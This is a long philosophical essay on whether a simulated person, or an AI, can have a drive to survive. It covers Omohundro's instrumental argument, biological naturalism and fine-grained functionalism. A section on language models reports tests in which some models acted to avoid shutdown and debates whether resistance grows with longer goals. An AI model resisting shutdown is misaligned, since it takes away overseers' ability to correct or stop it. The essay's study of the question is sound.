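The simulated person's shivering is built in, but it helps only against cold. She turns the dial because she has worked out that she should, which requires her to remember the gauge and understand what it measures. If she sleeps through the hour and a half in which the computer overheats, the gauge won't help unless it has an alarm. But reasoning can protect her from dangers that none of her ancestors faced.

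In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that most goals give a system a reason to go on existing. A machine built to win at chess cannot win after somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to stay on even if nobody gave it a fear of death. He was writing about AI, but the argument also applies to the simulated person. If she wants to see her daughter graduate in June, she needs the host computer to last until then. She also wants to live for its own sake, so believing that her life depends on the computer is enough to make her want to protect it.

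According to a summary of *investigating the role of agency in ai x risk*, the argument may hold only weakly, or may not apply to the goals that advanced AI is likely to have. It also depends on how far ahead the goals reach. If the simulated person wanted only to be comfortable for the next five minutes, a fault that takes an hour and a half to stop the computer would give her no reason to get up.

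Demski thinks it matters little whether people care about something for its own sake or as a means to something else, as long as they care just as strongly. Sahil doubts that knowing what they should protect makes people care that strongly, and he cites people who don't feel pain normally as evidence.

### People born without pain

On Sahil's account, people who detect pain but feel no urge to avoid it know that they should look after themselves and still don't. In a note to *What, if not agency?*, Demski wonders whether this is true, or whether they come to harm because they don't find out in time that something is wrong. Medical reports on people born without pain support Demski's doubt more than they support Sahil's account.

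The closest parallel to the simulated person is someone with congenital insensitivity to pain with anhidrosis (the inability to sweat). *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain With Anhidrosis* (2025) explains that people with the disorder cannot feel pain or temperature, although they can still feel touch. On a hot day, a child with the disorder neither feels the heat nor sweats to cool down, so she may develop an extreme, life-threatening fever.

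*Multidisciplinary Approach for Dental Management of Congenital Insensitivity to Pain with Anhidrosis* (2026) cites earlier findings that nearly 20% of affected children died before age three. Children that young don't know how to protect themselves from heat or injury, so their deaths cannot support Sahil by showing that such knowledge fails to motivate people. The disorder often has other effects too, and *Clinical and genetic characteristics of three patients with congenital insensitivity to pain* (2024) lists intellectual disability among its symptoms. It also describes a child whom doctors first saw at 12 months but did not diagnose until age two.

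The 2026 report adds that outcomes have improved considerably, and attributes this to earlier diagnosis, close monitoring and better-coordinated care. This is a judgment from clinical experience, and nobody can say how much each change contributed. Still, it suggests that other people can largely make up for a child's missing sense by monitoring her temperature.

Older patients can do some of this work themselves. *Clinical features for diagnosis and management of patients with PRDM12 congenital insensitivity* (2016) concerns another inherited form of pain insensitivity, in which patients have normal intelligence. It recommends daily checks for injuries, particularly to the feet, hands and joints. Parents watch for eye damage, infections and broken bones at first, and the patients later take over for life. Their knowledge stands in for the missing signal, but it is slow and takes constant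 effort. Most people feel a stone in their shoe at once, whereas someone who relies on a daily check may not find the wound until evening. A simulated person who looked at her gauge once a day would probably miss a fault that stops the computer in an hour and a half.

Pain may motivate people as well as inform them. *When Pain Cannot Protect* (Rangith, 2026) describes a woman in her early twenties who had never felt pain and whose self-harm became severe. Rangith regards pain as a basic biological deterrent to injury, which this woman lacked. But she also had a personality disorder and had harmed herself since early life, so her case cannot show how much difference the missing deterrent made. To test Sahil's claim properly, researchers would need to study people who detect pain and understand what it means but feel no urge to avoid it, whereas most of the patients in these reports lack the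 pain signal itself.

### Reasoning about unseen simulators

The simulated person might start to protect herself without any message from the aliens. The commenter who tries to be interesting or helpful to possible simulators does so without a gauge or a phone call. The commenter calls this a direct counterexample to Sahil's prediction that minds cut off from their hardware will not defend themselves very wilfully.

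It does show that reasoning can direct a person's efforts beyond the simulation, but she would find it hard to learn whether those efforts were working. If one blanket isn't enough, she still feels cold ten minutes later and fetches another. She could, however, be interesting for forty years without learning whether anyone was watching or whether the aliens would have preferred her to be quiet.

The two sides in the dialogue disagree about how much this matters. The defender of computationalism points out that people give to charities whose effects they never see, and use indirect evidence to choose between them. The critic replies that someone who relies on such evidence could be wrong about how to judge charities in general and never find out. The commenter's strategy is more exposed to this problem than charitable giving, because donors can at least read reports from people who have visited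 the projects.

The strategy also works by getting someone else to look after the host computer. Young children survive the same way, so that doesn't make it a bad strategy. But Sahil claims only that it is difficult for a simulated mind to care for its hardware, and it could still be difficult even though one commenter thought of an ingenious way to do it.

### Sahil's prediction about language models

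Sahil applies the same reasoning to language models, the systems behind chatbots. He predicts that they will be too "stuck in simulation" to defend themselves very wilfully. *What, if not agency?* compares even an AI with superhuman abilities in other areas to a person who cannot feel pain. Such an AI might know what it had to do to survive and still not do it. Sahil doesn't think this will last for ever, but he expects serious self-protection to lag behind other abilities.

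A language model is only loosely comparable to the simulated person. She has a complete set of urges that concern the wrong body, whereas the model is not a copy of a body. It has no simulated chill to distract it from its hardware, but it also has no built-in concern for warmth that engineers could redirect.

Demski thinks engineers could supply the concern through reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for some results and penalises it for others. For example, they could penalise a robot for grinding its gears. A commenter on *What, if not agency?* suggests doing the same with processor temperature and battery health, and says the system would then care about them in the same sense that the copy cares about simulated temperature. Sahil replies to Demski that it is unclear what kind of caring this would be. Part of this disagreement is the old one about functionalism, because a functionalist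 will think that any state with the right causal role counts as caring.

Another commenter has a simpler explanation for why language models resist shutdown so little. They mostly pursue short-term aims, and a system has little reason to stay on without a long-term goal. If this is right, docile models would not confirm Sahil's theory, because both explanations predict them. Their predictions differ as models take on longer tasks, since the commenter expects resistance to grow with the length of the goals.

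In tests during 2025 and 2026, some language models acted to avoid shutdown. Researchers disagree about whether the models were trying to preserve themselves or only to finish their assigned tasks.

Such results don't refute Sahil outright, because he allows that models can produce what Demski calls a "caricature of self-defense" without really trying. But unless he says how to tell the caricature from the real thing, he could explain away almost any result. A commenter on *Questioning Computationalism* complains that Sahil's side could go on crediting the humans who help an AI until all the humans are dead. Demski similarly worries that Sahil could point to an AI's dependence on people until it had replaced the whole global economy. Demski thinks the view might still yield a prediction about Vending-Bench 2, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business.

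Even if Sahil is right, a system that looks after itself badly may still be harmful. One reader of *What, if not agency?* points out that people don't avoid death very rationally either, since far fewer demand research into ageing than one would expect. The reader thinks an AI could be just as poorly integrated and still pursue its other goals ruthlessly.

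## The case that only a living body has survival drives

The aliens could answer much of Sahil's complaint by connecting the host computer's temperature to the simulated person's skin. Some philosophers and biologists would still deny that she had a drive to survive. They think such a drive requires a real stake, and that only a living body, which makes and repairs itself, has the right kind.

The idea owes a lot to the philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote that an organism "has to keep going, because to be going is its very existence". The neuroscientist Anil Seth uses the sentence as a motto for his own theory in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. A stone can last the night without doing anything, but a sleeping woman has to keep breathing, pumping blood and burning sugar. She also replaces most of the water in her body every few weeks. If all this stopped for good,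 the matter would remain but she would be gone. Jonas thought this was why an organism, unlike a stone, is concerned about its own existence.

The last step needs an argument, because a candle flame also exists only as long as it keeps burning, and it isn't concerned about anything. Later writers have tried to explain what an organism has that a flame lacks.

### How living things make themselves

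In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described more exactly the process that an organism keeps going. They called it autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-making. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces its own components. These components regenerate the network and form the boundary between the system and its surroundings. In a living cell, for example, chemical reactions produce the molecules of the membrane, and the membrane holds in the chemicals that the reactions need. A car factory isn't autopoietic, because it produces cars rather than its own components.

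In *Is Metabolism Necessary?* (1998), the philosopher Margaret Boden describes autopoiesis as a special case of homeostasis. A cell keeps its whole organisation steady, not just one quantity as a thermostat does.

Computers can model this process. In 1977, Milan Zeleny described a program in which simplified molecules move around a grid under about twenty rules. When a catalyst meets two units of raw material, it turns them into a link. Links join into chains, and a chain can close into a ring around the catalyst. The ring lets raw material in but keeps the catalyst and loose links from leaving. When part of the ring decays, it can repair itself. Yet neither Zeleny nor Maturana and Varela thought the ring was alive. Maturana and Varela required autopoiesis "in the physical space", and the ring existed only on the grid. In *Computer Based Life, Possibilities and Impossibilities*, Dorin (1996)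 accepts a similar requirement and therefore proposes a different goal for people who want to create life in a computer.

The simulated person has trillions of simulated cells, each far more detailed than Zeleny's ring. But the reason for denying that the ring is alive also applies to these cells, because nothing they do produces or repairs the host computer's chips.

For Maturana and Varela, a system either has autopoiesis or is dead, so nothing in their definition makes one living state better than another. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo therefore added adaptivity, the ability to register whether conditions are getting better or worse and adjust accordingly. The philosopher Evan Thompson (2011) agrees that living things need it. His example is bacteria, which swim towards sugar because more food is better for them than less. Similarly, the woman in bed starts to shiver long before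 the cold could kill her, whereas a candle flame does nothing to find more wax.

Di Paolo also emphasised precariousness, which means that each process in a system would run down without the others. Heart muscle soon fails without oxygen from the lungs, and the muscles that work the lungs soon fail without blood from the heart. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) describe such developments as extensions of the original theory, and perhaps even departures from it. *Mind the matter* (Harrison, Rorot and Laukaityte, 2022) quotes the cognitive scientist Tom Froese, who calls precariousness "the original reason why things matter" to an individual. On this view, the blanket matters to the woman because her body's processes would run down without the warmth.

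The simulated person is adaptive, at least in the sense that her simulated body responds to a chill exactly as the original's would. It's harder to say whether she is precarious. *The theoretical foundations of enaction* (Beer and Di Paolo, 2023) distinguishes systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility, and illustrates all three with a purely digital object, the glider. The glider is a pattern of five live squares in the Game of Life, where simple rules decide at each step which squares on a grid are live. Every four steps, it rebuilds itself one square further along a diagonal. It lasts only as long as it keeps doing this, and a single stray live square in its path can destroy it.

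However, no part of the computer breaks when a glider does, because the memory stores an empty square as easily as a live one. The chips that store the state of the simulated person's heart also work as well after it stops as they did before. The parts of the computer that represent her heart and lungs don't depend on each other the way the organs do within the simulation. Anyone who thinks precariousness makes things matter has to decide whether what counts is the dependence between the simulated organs or its absence in the hardware.

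### Boden's three senses of metabolism

Boden asks whether anything that exists only in a computer could be alive, as some artificial life researchers believe. Her answer depends on what "metabolism" means, and she distinguishes three senses of the word.

In the weakest sense, a thing metabolises if it needs energy to exist. Virtual creatures and the simulated person metabolise in this sense, because they stop existing if the computer running them loses power.

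A stronger sense requires each individual to have its own supply of energy, which it uses for its activities. Elmer and Elsie, two robot "tortoises" that the neurologist Grey Walter built around 1950, met this requirement. They moved around the floor on battery power and stopped from time to time to recharge. Many programs give a virtual animal an energy level that rises when it eats and falls when it fights, but this is only a number, and the computer runs on mains electricity. Likewise, if the simulated person skips dinner, her simulated blood sugar falls but the host computer receives as much power as before.

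In the strongest sense, which Boden thinks is the one biologists mean, metabolism is an organism's use of energy to build and maintain its own body. The organism takes in matter, turns it into its own substance, stores spare energy and gets rid of waste. Grey Walter's tortoises did none of this, since he built their bodies and they used energy only to run them. Boden concludes that metabolism in this sense requires a physical body and a complex biochemistry, which excludes all purely virtual life and the kinds of robots engineers were then planning. She allows that people might one day make living things from an unfamiliar biochemistry.

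Boden's main example is *Creatures*, a 1990s computer game whose inhabitants, called norns, are distant forerunners of the simulated person. A newly hatched norn has a brain of 1,000 artificial neurons and a body chemistry of 255 chemicals, with reactions that model the use of glucose and the production of antibodies. Players had to feed the norns and protect them from predators, and some players grieved when one died. Boden objects that a norn contains no actual glucose and that its chemistry isn't a realistic model of molecular processes. The aliens' simulation would model those processes realistically, but it wouldn't contain actual glucose either.

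Boden says that words such as "eat" and "hungry" should strictly be in inverted commas when applied to norns, but that "learn" should not, because norns really change their behaviour through experience. A program can therefore really learn, just as it can really subtract, but it can only model hunger, as it can only model warmth.

This classification goes further than Boden's argument about metabolism. A functionalist could agree that the copy isn't alive and still think that the copy is hungry, since functionalism is a theory of minds, not of life. To deny that the copy is hungry, Boden also needs to claim that hunger requires a body that really uses food. That claim doesn't follow from the meaning of "metabolism", though many people would find it natural.

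Boden also discusses programs written by the botanist Tom Ray that copy themselves, compete and evolve. In a project called the Digital Reserve, they moved across a network of real computers in search of unused memory. Boden says they weren't alive, because they didn't make or repair the computers. But they competed for something they needed from the computers that ran them, whereas the simulated person's efforts to get food and warmth gain her nothing from the computer that runs her.

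### Predicting in order to stay alive

Seth defends biological naturalism, which he defines as the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. His argument starts from predictive processing, the theory of perception he favours, which holds that the brain constantly predicts the signals it is about to receive and corrects its predictions when they are wrong. On this theory, what a person sees is the brain's best guess. The woman in bed may see a dark shape by her feet as a cat until it fails to move, and then see it as a folded blanket.

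The brain can also remove an error by acting to make the prediction come true. Seth thinks this matters most for signals from inside the body, and he calls the process interoceptive inference. Suppose the woman's brain predicts a body temperature of 37 °C and the signals indicate 36 °C. Her brain keeps the prediction as a target, and she shivers and reaches for the blanket until the signals match it. If her brain lowered the prediction to 36 °C instead, she would go on getting colder.

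A simple formula shows how the size of the error can guide her. If her brain expects temperatures to vary around 37 °C by about half a degree, following a bell curve, then up to a constant the surprise of a reading T is

(T − 37)² / (2 × 0.5²).

In the model of the temperature loop, keeping surprise low is the same thing as keeping warm. With the figures used earlier, the woman who neither shivers nor has a blanket ends up at 30 °C, where her surprise is 98. Shivering lowers her surprise to about 0.2, and shivering under a blanket lowers it to nearly zero.

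Seth links this to the free energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's ambitious theory. Far more arrangements of a body's molecules are dead than alive, so an organism has to work to stay in the few states in which it can live. It does so by keeping down a quantity called free energy. The organism can't work out the surprise directly, but it can in principle work out free energy from its sensory signals. Because free energy is never smaller than the surprise, keeping it low also limits the surprise. On Seth's reading, a cell that maintains its membrane and a brain that keeps the body warm are both keeping free energy low.

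Seth uses this account to explain felt urges. We use vision mostly to find out what is there, so a blanket looks like an object with a shape and a place. Cold and hunger feel bad and warmth feels good because interoception mostly helps keep the body alive. Individual cells also need to stay alive, since each neuron has to maintain itself while it helps to maintain the body. A computer has no such need at any level, and its chips don't rebuild themselves.

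A simulation can easily reproduce the calculation of surprise. The copy's simulated brain predicts a body temperature of 37 °C, and her simulated shivering reduces the error just as real shivering would. If the right predictions were enough to produce felt urges, she would have those urges. Seth therefore relies on the part of his theory that connects prediction to real metabolism, arguing that prediction in an organism is a continuous physical process that an algorithm can describe but not reproduce.

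That connection is the most disputed part of his account. Seth notes that researchers disagree about the larger claims of the free energy principle. Reichert, in *Is biology necessary for consciousness?*, doubts that the principle unites perception with the processes of life. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes the defence of biological naturalism but thinks the ambitious form of predictive processing that Seth adopts is probably a mistake.

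### Consciousness and survival drives need separate arguments

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, the journal that accepted Seth's article, is publishing it with replies. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, a blog post that discusses several of them, reports that the philosopher Leonard Dung reduces Seth's arguments to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Only living systems can have a certain feature.
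2. Consciousness requires that feature.
3. Therefore, only living systems can be conscious.

Seth's candidates for the feature include autopoiesis and predictive processing tied to metabolism. Dung argues that Seth gives no good reason to believe the second premise for any of them.

Other replies give reasons why the premise is hard to support. The philosopher Matthias Michel points out that sponges, bacteria and yeast also keep their free energy down, and that people regulate their body temperature and fight infections unconsciously. Stephen Fleming and Nicholas Shea ask Seth to test whether the features he discusses occur only where there is consciousness. They expect the features to fail this test, since all organisms are autopoietic and predictive processing may occur throughout the nervous system.

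Seth can reply that he never said these features were enough for consciousness, just as oxygen is needed for fire but isn't enough to start one. That is fair, but we know that fire needs oxygen because fires go out when we take the oxygen away. A similar test of Seth's view would remove the self-making from a conscious person and leave everything else in place. The aliens' simulation comes close to this, but the copy would say she was cold whether or not she felt anything, so we couldn't learn the result from what she said.

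Reichert raises a related difficulty. Since Seth doesn't think all living things are conscious, he needs something besides life to distinguish the conscious ones. Seth suggests that it may be the way some organisms combine many kinds of signals to survive. Reichert asks whether the signal processing might then be what matters for consciousness, with life merely the setting in which it evolved.

Most of this literature is about consciousness, and the objections apply differently to survival drives. Michel mentions yeast and sleeping people because they aren't conscious, but they do keep themselves alive. If self-making explained survival drives and not consciousness, we would expect to find self-making in these cases. We can therefore replace "consciousness" with "a survival drive" in Dung's version and ask again whether the second premise is true.

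If a survival drive is a regulatory loop, the claim that only a living body has one is false, because a fan that speeds up as a computer warms is part of such a loop. If a drive is a real stake in survival, the system must by definition maintain itself, but it doesn't have to be alive, since a candle flame has such a stake. If a drive is a felt urge, it requires consciousness, so Seth's argument and the objections to it apply directly.

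The desire to live is the hardest case. Jonas and Froese would say that nobody could want to go on living unless her existence depended on what she did. This is a plausible account of how such desires began, because animals that didn't look after themselves left few descendants. But it doesn't follow that every later desire to live needs the same basis. The simulated person's desire has the same history as the original's up to the scan, and it still leads her to look both ways before she crosses a simulated road.

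### Machines with vulnerable bodies

If a drive to survive does require a body that maintains itself, engineers might be able to build such a body. Harrison and colleagues describe a 2019 proposal by Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio for robots with soft, easily damaged bodies. Engineers usually make a robot tougher or give it more computing power, but Man and Damasio would start by "introducing vulnerability", so that the robot has to keep its body within a narrow range of conditions or stop working. Harrison and colleagues think this kind of risk is the key to robots that care what happens to them.

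Based on the proposal, the aliens could put the host computer inside a soft robot and connect the simulated person's brain to the robot's sensors and muscles instead of to a simulated body. If the robot overheated, she would feel hot and move it into the shade, which would also cool the computer. Like connecting the computer's temperature to her simulated skin, this would give her integration, but the simulation would no longer be perfect. Boden would still say that she wasn't alive, because her robot body wouldn't grow or make its own parts.

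Seth and his critics disagree about whether this last difference matters. Seth accepts that a robot could have real homeostasis but denies that it could have autopoiesis. According to the blog post on the replies, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that a robot could have autopoiesis too, and the post's author thinks desktop computers arguably already do. Whether they do depends on how much of itself a system has to make. A computer that restores damaged files from a backup replaces some of its own parts, but it can't make a new chip. A robot that mined metal and printed all its own components would be much closer to a cell. Seth could insist that only the biological version counts, but then he would have to explain why. Reichert asks why it should matter for consciousness that animals consist of cells that regenerate.

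Kleiner argues in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that biological naturalists face a general dilemma. If they choose a definite property, such as self-maintenance or a particular kind of analogue computing, they might have to count some machines as alive, because engineers are already building systems with some of these properties and may soon add others. If they instead keep switching to whatever property machines still lack, their view rests only on what machines don't yet have.

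Kleiner prefers to avoid the problem by defining biological naturalism without mentioning life. On his definition, the view is true if no single kind of formal description, whether a computer program or any other mathematical object, captures what makes organisms able to feel. Running the right program would then not be enough to make the copy feel cold. The aliens' simulation would still be possible, since they could have an exact description of one woman even if no description captured what all feeling creatures share. But this definition only specifies what consciousness isn't, and it gives no reason to think that consciousness has anything to do with staying alive.

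The dilemma is less serious for survival drives. Someone who thinks that a drive to survive requires self-maintenance can accept that machines qualify if they maintain themselves. But they must then broaden "only a living body" to "only a body that maintains itself", which may be what Jonas's argument supported all along.

### Pausing, restoring and running her twice

The simulated person can die inside the simulation, but the aliens can also pause her, restore her from a saved state or run her on two computers at once, which nobody can do to the original. Seth explains that computer scientists call ordinary computation "immortal" because a program can outlast any machine it runs on. This might suggest that nothing is at stake when she pulls up her blanket.

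Suppose the aliens pause the program for a hundred years. She does nothing to maintain herself during this time, yet when they restart it, she reaches for the blanket as if nothing had happened. The original would die within minutes if her body stopped like this, but some living things can stop for much longer. Boden notes that a frozen spore may have no metabolism at all, yet we don't call it dead if it could start again. Maturana and Varela think any interruption of autopoiesis is death. Their view is hard to accept, since clinics freeze human embryos for years and some later develop into healthy children. A thawed spore needs food as much as it did before, so pausing suspends its stake in survival without removing it.

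Restoring a saved state is more puzzling. Say the simulated person kicks off her blanket and freezes to death at four in the morning, and the aliens load the state they saved at midnight. Freezing ended her existence only if the woman who then wakes up is somebody new with the same memories. Philosophers have long disagreed about cases like this, but we may not need to settle the matter. The aliens also scanned the original down to the molecule, and if she froze, they could, with enough skill, use the scan to build another living body. It would still be odd to say that the scan ended her stake in keeping warm. A backup gives other people something they can do after a person's death, but it doesn't make her own efforts to stay alive pointless.

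Restoring a backup also won't save her by itself if the program always gives the same result from the same starting point. If the aliens restore the midnight state without changing anything, she will kick off her blanket and die at four again. They have to intervene, perhaps by warming the room, roughly as a nurse does for a patient.

The same applies if they run her on two computers. If a fan fails on one, the other carries on, so the second computer gives her some protection against a danger she knows nothing about. It doesn't protect her from her own mistakes, because both copies behave identically, and if one freezes to death, so does the other. If the aliens make one of the bedrooms colder, the copies start to lead different lives, and one can die while the other sleeps, as can happen with identical twins.

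These possibilities change what threatens her and who can rescue her, but none of them removes her stake. The more serious objection is that her own activity doesn't maintain the host computer. A defender of the copy can answer that the original doesn't maintain the sun either, though she would die without it. Proponents of the living-body view can reply that the sun isn't part of her, whereas the copy physically consists of the host computer. The original preserves the matter that keeps her warm, while the copy, in keeping warm, preserves a pattern in a machine that would have gone on working anyway.

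Whether the copy has a stake in her own survival depends on what she is. If she is the pattern, she has a real stake, in the sense used so far, because the pattern ends when her simulated body fails to maintain itself. By that standard, a glider would have one too. If she is the machine, or if a stake requires a system to make its own physical parts, she has none.

The living-body view needs the stricter requirement, but it's unclear why a desire to live should depend on it. A patient on a ventilator depends on a machine she didn't make and can't repair, yet she may want to live as much as anyone else. Her cells still make and repair themselves, and followers of Jonas can say that this is what matters. They would then have to explain how this activity contributes to her wanting to live, since she is unaware of it and would want the same things if she had never heard of cells.

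## The case that the fine detail of living tissue is part of the function

Fine-grained functionalists can suggest how the upkeep of a person's cells might contribute to her wanting to live. They think the chemistry that keeps a neuron alive also affects when it fires and how it changes with experience, so this chemistry is part of how she thinks. In their view, a brain does much more than pass signals between neurons, and computer models usually leave out most of the rest.

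In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, Godfrey-Smith distinguishes this view from Searle's. Searle holds that a computer only simulates thinking, whereas Godfrey-Smith accepts that a robot can really learn and perceive, in a broad sense. But an animal's learning is bound up with its metabolism and the robot's isn't, so the two share only broad features. He therefore sees no reason to think the robot's experiences, if it had any, would be much like ours.

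### Functional duplicates

Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, argues that functional similarity is always a matter of degree, though philosophers often write as if a machine either is a functional duplicate of a brain or isn't. He uses timing to show why. Suppose a chip does the work of a neuron but takes a millisecond longer. Whether it does the same thing depends on whether we count only the signal's arrival or also its exact timing. Godfrey-Smith thinks it makes no sense to ask how accurate the timing must be in a "perfect" duplicate. We rarely need to ask this about software, since a program like Microsoft Word still works on machines that run it at different speeds.

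Small delays can add up. If a signal passes through fifty such chips between the cold skin and the hand, the hand reaches the blanket a twentieth of a second late. That delay hardly matters, but inside the brain even a few milliseconds can matter a lot. Many synapses get stronger if the first neuron fires just before the second and weaker if it fires just after. A slow chip could therefore weaken a synapse that the original neuron would have strengthened.

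This is a problem for chips in a living head, which have to keep pace with the neurons around them. It is less of a problem for the aliens' simulation, because a slow computer doesn't change the order in which the simulated neurons fire.

Chalmers replies that neurons are noisy, so a brain never repeats an action in quite the same way. A chip that stays within the normal range of variation does as well as the neuron itself can reliably do. Godfrey-Smith answers that a living neuron also changes as it works, so it responds differently when the same stimulus comes again. These changes build up over time, and comparing single responses misses them. This is a good objection to a chip with fixed rules, but engineers might design one whose rules change with use as a neuron's do. Godfrey-Smith would then have to point to some other difference.

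### The molecular storm

A cell's chemistry takes place in water, at a scale of nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). Godfrey-Smith calls the conditions there a "molecular storm", a term he takes from the biophysicist Peter Hoffman. Water molecules hit each larger molecule trillions of times a second, and the forces on the working parts of the cell are much stronger than any they can exert. These parts work by making some random movements slightly more likely than others, rather than by simply pushing things into place as the parts of a mill do.

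Each molecule also has many side effects, and even the simplest known cells involve hundreds of chemicals. Godfrey-Smith suspects that no simpler metabolism ever existed, though he admits the evidence is uncertain. On this view, life began when a messy chemistry became more orderly.

Sensing is part of this chemistry even in bacteria. *E. coli* compares the chemicals around it with those it detected a few seconds earlier. It keeps swimming straight if conditions are improving, and tumbles into a random new direction if they are getting worse. Godfrey-Smith calls this "proto-cognitive" because the bacterium senses and responds in ways that help it stay alive. A digital camera also senses and computes, but it doesn't maintain a metabolism by doing so.

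The storm matters for keeping warm because temperature measures how violent it is. As a rule of thumb, reactions in living things run two to three times as fast for every rise of 10 °C, so cooling a brain from 37 °C to 36 °C slows its reactions by roughly 7 to 10 per cent. Cold therefore affects the woman in bed in two ways. Nerves in her skin send signals to her brain, and if her core temperature falls, reactions throughout her brain slow down. A program that receives temperature as a number has only the first effect, unless a programmer adds the second.

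But the second effect doesn't always help her survive. People with severe hypothermia become confused, and some take their clothes off. A copy without this detail would be less like the original but might be better at keeping warm.

### Parts that do several jobs

Godfrey-Smith credits the philosopher Rosa Cao with persuading him that the biological details matter. In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, Cao (2022) argues that evolution has thoroughly entangled the brain's metabolism with its information processing. Engineers often give each part of a machine a single job, which makes the part easy to replace, but a part of the brain usually has several jobs, and a substitute would have to do them all. If a part had five unrelated jobs, and one material in ten could do any given job, only one material in 100,000 could do all five.

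Cells use the molecule ATP as fuel, for example, but Cao cites research showing that neurons and astrocytes, the cells that support them, also use it to send signals. When cells use up ATP, some of it breaks down into adenosine, which builds up while people are awake and helps make them sleepy. Coffee keeps people awake largely by blocking the receptors for adenosine. Engineers who ran a brain's neurons on batteries would therefore remove one of the signals that make people sleepy, and would have to replace it.

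Cao's argument is compatible with Chalmers's principle that systems with the same organisation have the same experiences. Perhaps any system organised like a brain would feel what a brain feels, but only living tissue can be organised that way. She argues that although being greyish-pink isn't one of the brain's functions, there is probably no way to build a green brain that works exactly the same, because the green materials would behave differently.

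Cao is less sceptical about machines that reproduce a single, narrow ability under restricted conditions, because fewer of the brain's functions matter in such cases. Regulating temperature looks like a narrow ability, since even a thermostat can do some of it. A desire to live seems broader, because it involves memory, mood and plans for the future. If Cao is right, engineers should find it much easier to reproduce the regulatory loop than the desire to live.

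### Nitric oxide

When a neuron is active, calcium flows into it and switches on an enzyme that makes nitric oxide. The molecule is small enough to pass through cell membranes, so it reaches nearby cells whether or not a synapse connects them to the neuron. Godfrey-Smith notes that blood vessels and glia, the brain's supporting cells, also release it and take it up. Nitric oxide affects how easily synapses change and where neurons place their receptors. A model made only of neurons and synapses would contain nothing that could have these effects.

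A programmer can add them, however. If c is the concentration of nitric oxide at some point in the brain, a simple model is

∂c/∂t = D∇²c − λc + s.

The first term on the right describes how the gas spreads out, with D setting the speed. The second describes how it breaks down, at a rate λ, and s is the amount that nearby cells produce. The gas typically travels about √(D/λ) before breaking down. If D is 3,000 square micrometres per second and λ is 1 per second, that distance is about 55 micrometres, far enough to reach a few dozen neurons. These values are only illustrative, because estimates of how long the gas lasts in brain tissue vary widely.

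Nitric oxide also relaxes the muscle in the walls of blood vessels, which brings more blood to active areas of the brain and helps the body lose heat through the skin. The same molecule therefore helps a person learn and keep a steady temperature. A model that left it out would lose part of both processes, so a wiring diagram is too coarse to capture them. But a fairly short equation could represent the molecule's effects, so the example doesn't show that these processes require living tissue.

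### Spikes that may protect the neuron

Neurons often fire without receiving input, even though each spike, or electrical pulse, uses energy. In *Metabolically regulated spiking could serve neuronal energy homeostasis*, Chintaluri and Vogels (2023) propose that some of these spikes protect the neuron from its own metabolism.

The proposal depends on how cells make their fuel, ATP. Mitochondria use energy from food to pump protons across a membrane. The protons flow back through an enzyme that works like a turbine and turns ADP, the spent form of the fuel, back into ATP. An idle neuron uses little ATP, so it produces little ADP. Protons then build up, and the electrons that drive the pumps stall and begin to escape, forming reactive oxygen species, which damage cells in high doses. A spike helps because the neuron must then use ATP to pump ions back across its outer membrane. This produces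 more ADP, which lets protons flow through the enzyme again.

Too much activity also causes damage, because more electrons pass through the system and some escape along the way. The level of reactive oxygen species is therefore lowest at some moderate rate of energy use. In one of their models, Chintaluri and Vogels combine this level, ROS, with the difference between the neuron's ATP and the ideal amount, ATP*:

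signal = ROS × (ATP − ATP*).

| State of the model neuron | ATP | ROS | Signal | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little input, fuel unused | High | High | Strongly positive | Fires without input |
| Balanced | Near ideal | Low | Near zero | Fires only in response to input |
| Heavy input, fuel running out | Low | High | Strongly negative | Stays silent despite input |

This regulatory loop is inside a single cell, but other neurons also receive the protective spikes, so the cell's self-maintenance may affect the rest of the brain. A program whose neurons fire only in response to input would leave out this effect.

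The protective spikes in the loop are a response to unused fuel, so the loop is not a small case of hunger. The last row of the table is closer to hunger, since the neuron saves energy when it runs short. But a person wants dinner because her stomach, gut and fat tissue send signals long before her neurons run short of fuel. Her liver also releases sugar to keep them supplied.

Sleep is a better example. Chintaluri and Vogels also model fruit fly neurons that earlier experiments had linked to sleep. Part of an ion channel in these cells responds to reactive oxygen species and changes how readily the cells fire. If the model is right, a fly's need for sleep depends partly on chemistry inside the neurons that make it sleep.

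This remains a proposal. Low energy use is known to raise reactive oxygen species in other kinds of cell, but Chintaluri and Vogels say that nobody has observed this in neurons. They support the theory with computer models and list predictions that experimenters could test. The models run on ordinary computers, so a program can include this detail too once somebody knows about it.

### Brain rhythms and felt urges

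These examples suggest that fine details affect what a brain does, but a felt urge is an experience, and the details might not affect experience. Godfrey-Smith thinks experience depends on both the network of connections between neurons and the slower electrical rhythms that spread across large parts of the brain and show up in an EEG.

Some of his evidence comes from Bruno van Swinderen's laboratory, where researchers showed fruit flies two objects that flickered at different rates. When a fly attended to one of the objects, that object's flicker rate appeared in recordings of the fly's brain. Flies usually prefer the larger object. The researchers activated a reward circuit in the flies' brains to make the smaller one more attractive, and the flies then attended to it more often. A faster rhythm that the brain produces by itself also synchronized with the smaller object's flicker.

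Godfrey-Smith suggests that widespread rhythms could explain why an experience comes as a whole. Hunger, for example, affects a person's whole experience, making her irritable and drawing her attention to the smell from a bakery. But the fly experiments show only that the rhythms accompany attention, which may not involve feeling. Block also objects that electric lights constantly expose people to flicker that might disturb these rhythms. If the rhythms matter so much, we would expect flicker to have more obvious effects on experience. Godfrey-Smith calls this a good question and leaves it open.

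### Dennett and the hungry neuron

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended computational views of the mind for most of his career. He explained a mind by dividing it into simpler and simpler workers, until each did a job so basic that a machine could do it. In *Competition in the brain*, Dennett (2008) wrote that he still thought this was basically right but that he had stopped dividing too soon. He had come to believe that neurons have to compete for the energy and raw materials they need. In a computer, the power supply feeds every circuit regardless of how useful it has been, so circuits don't have to compete for power.

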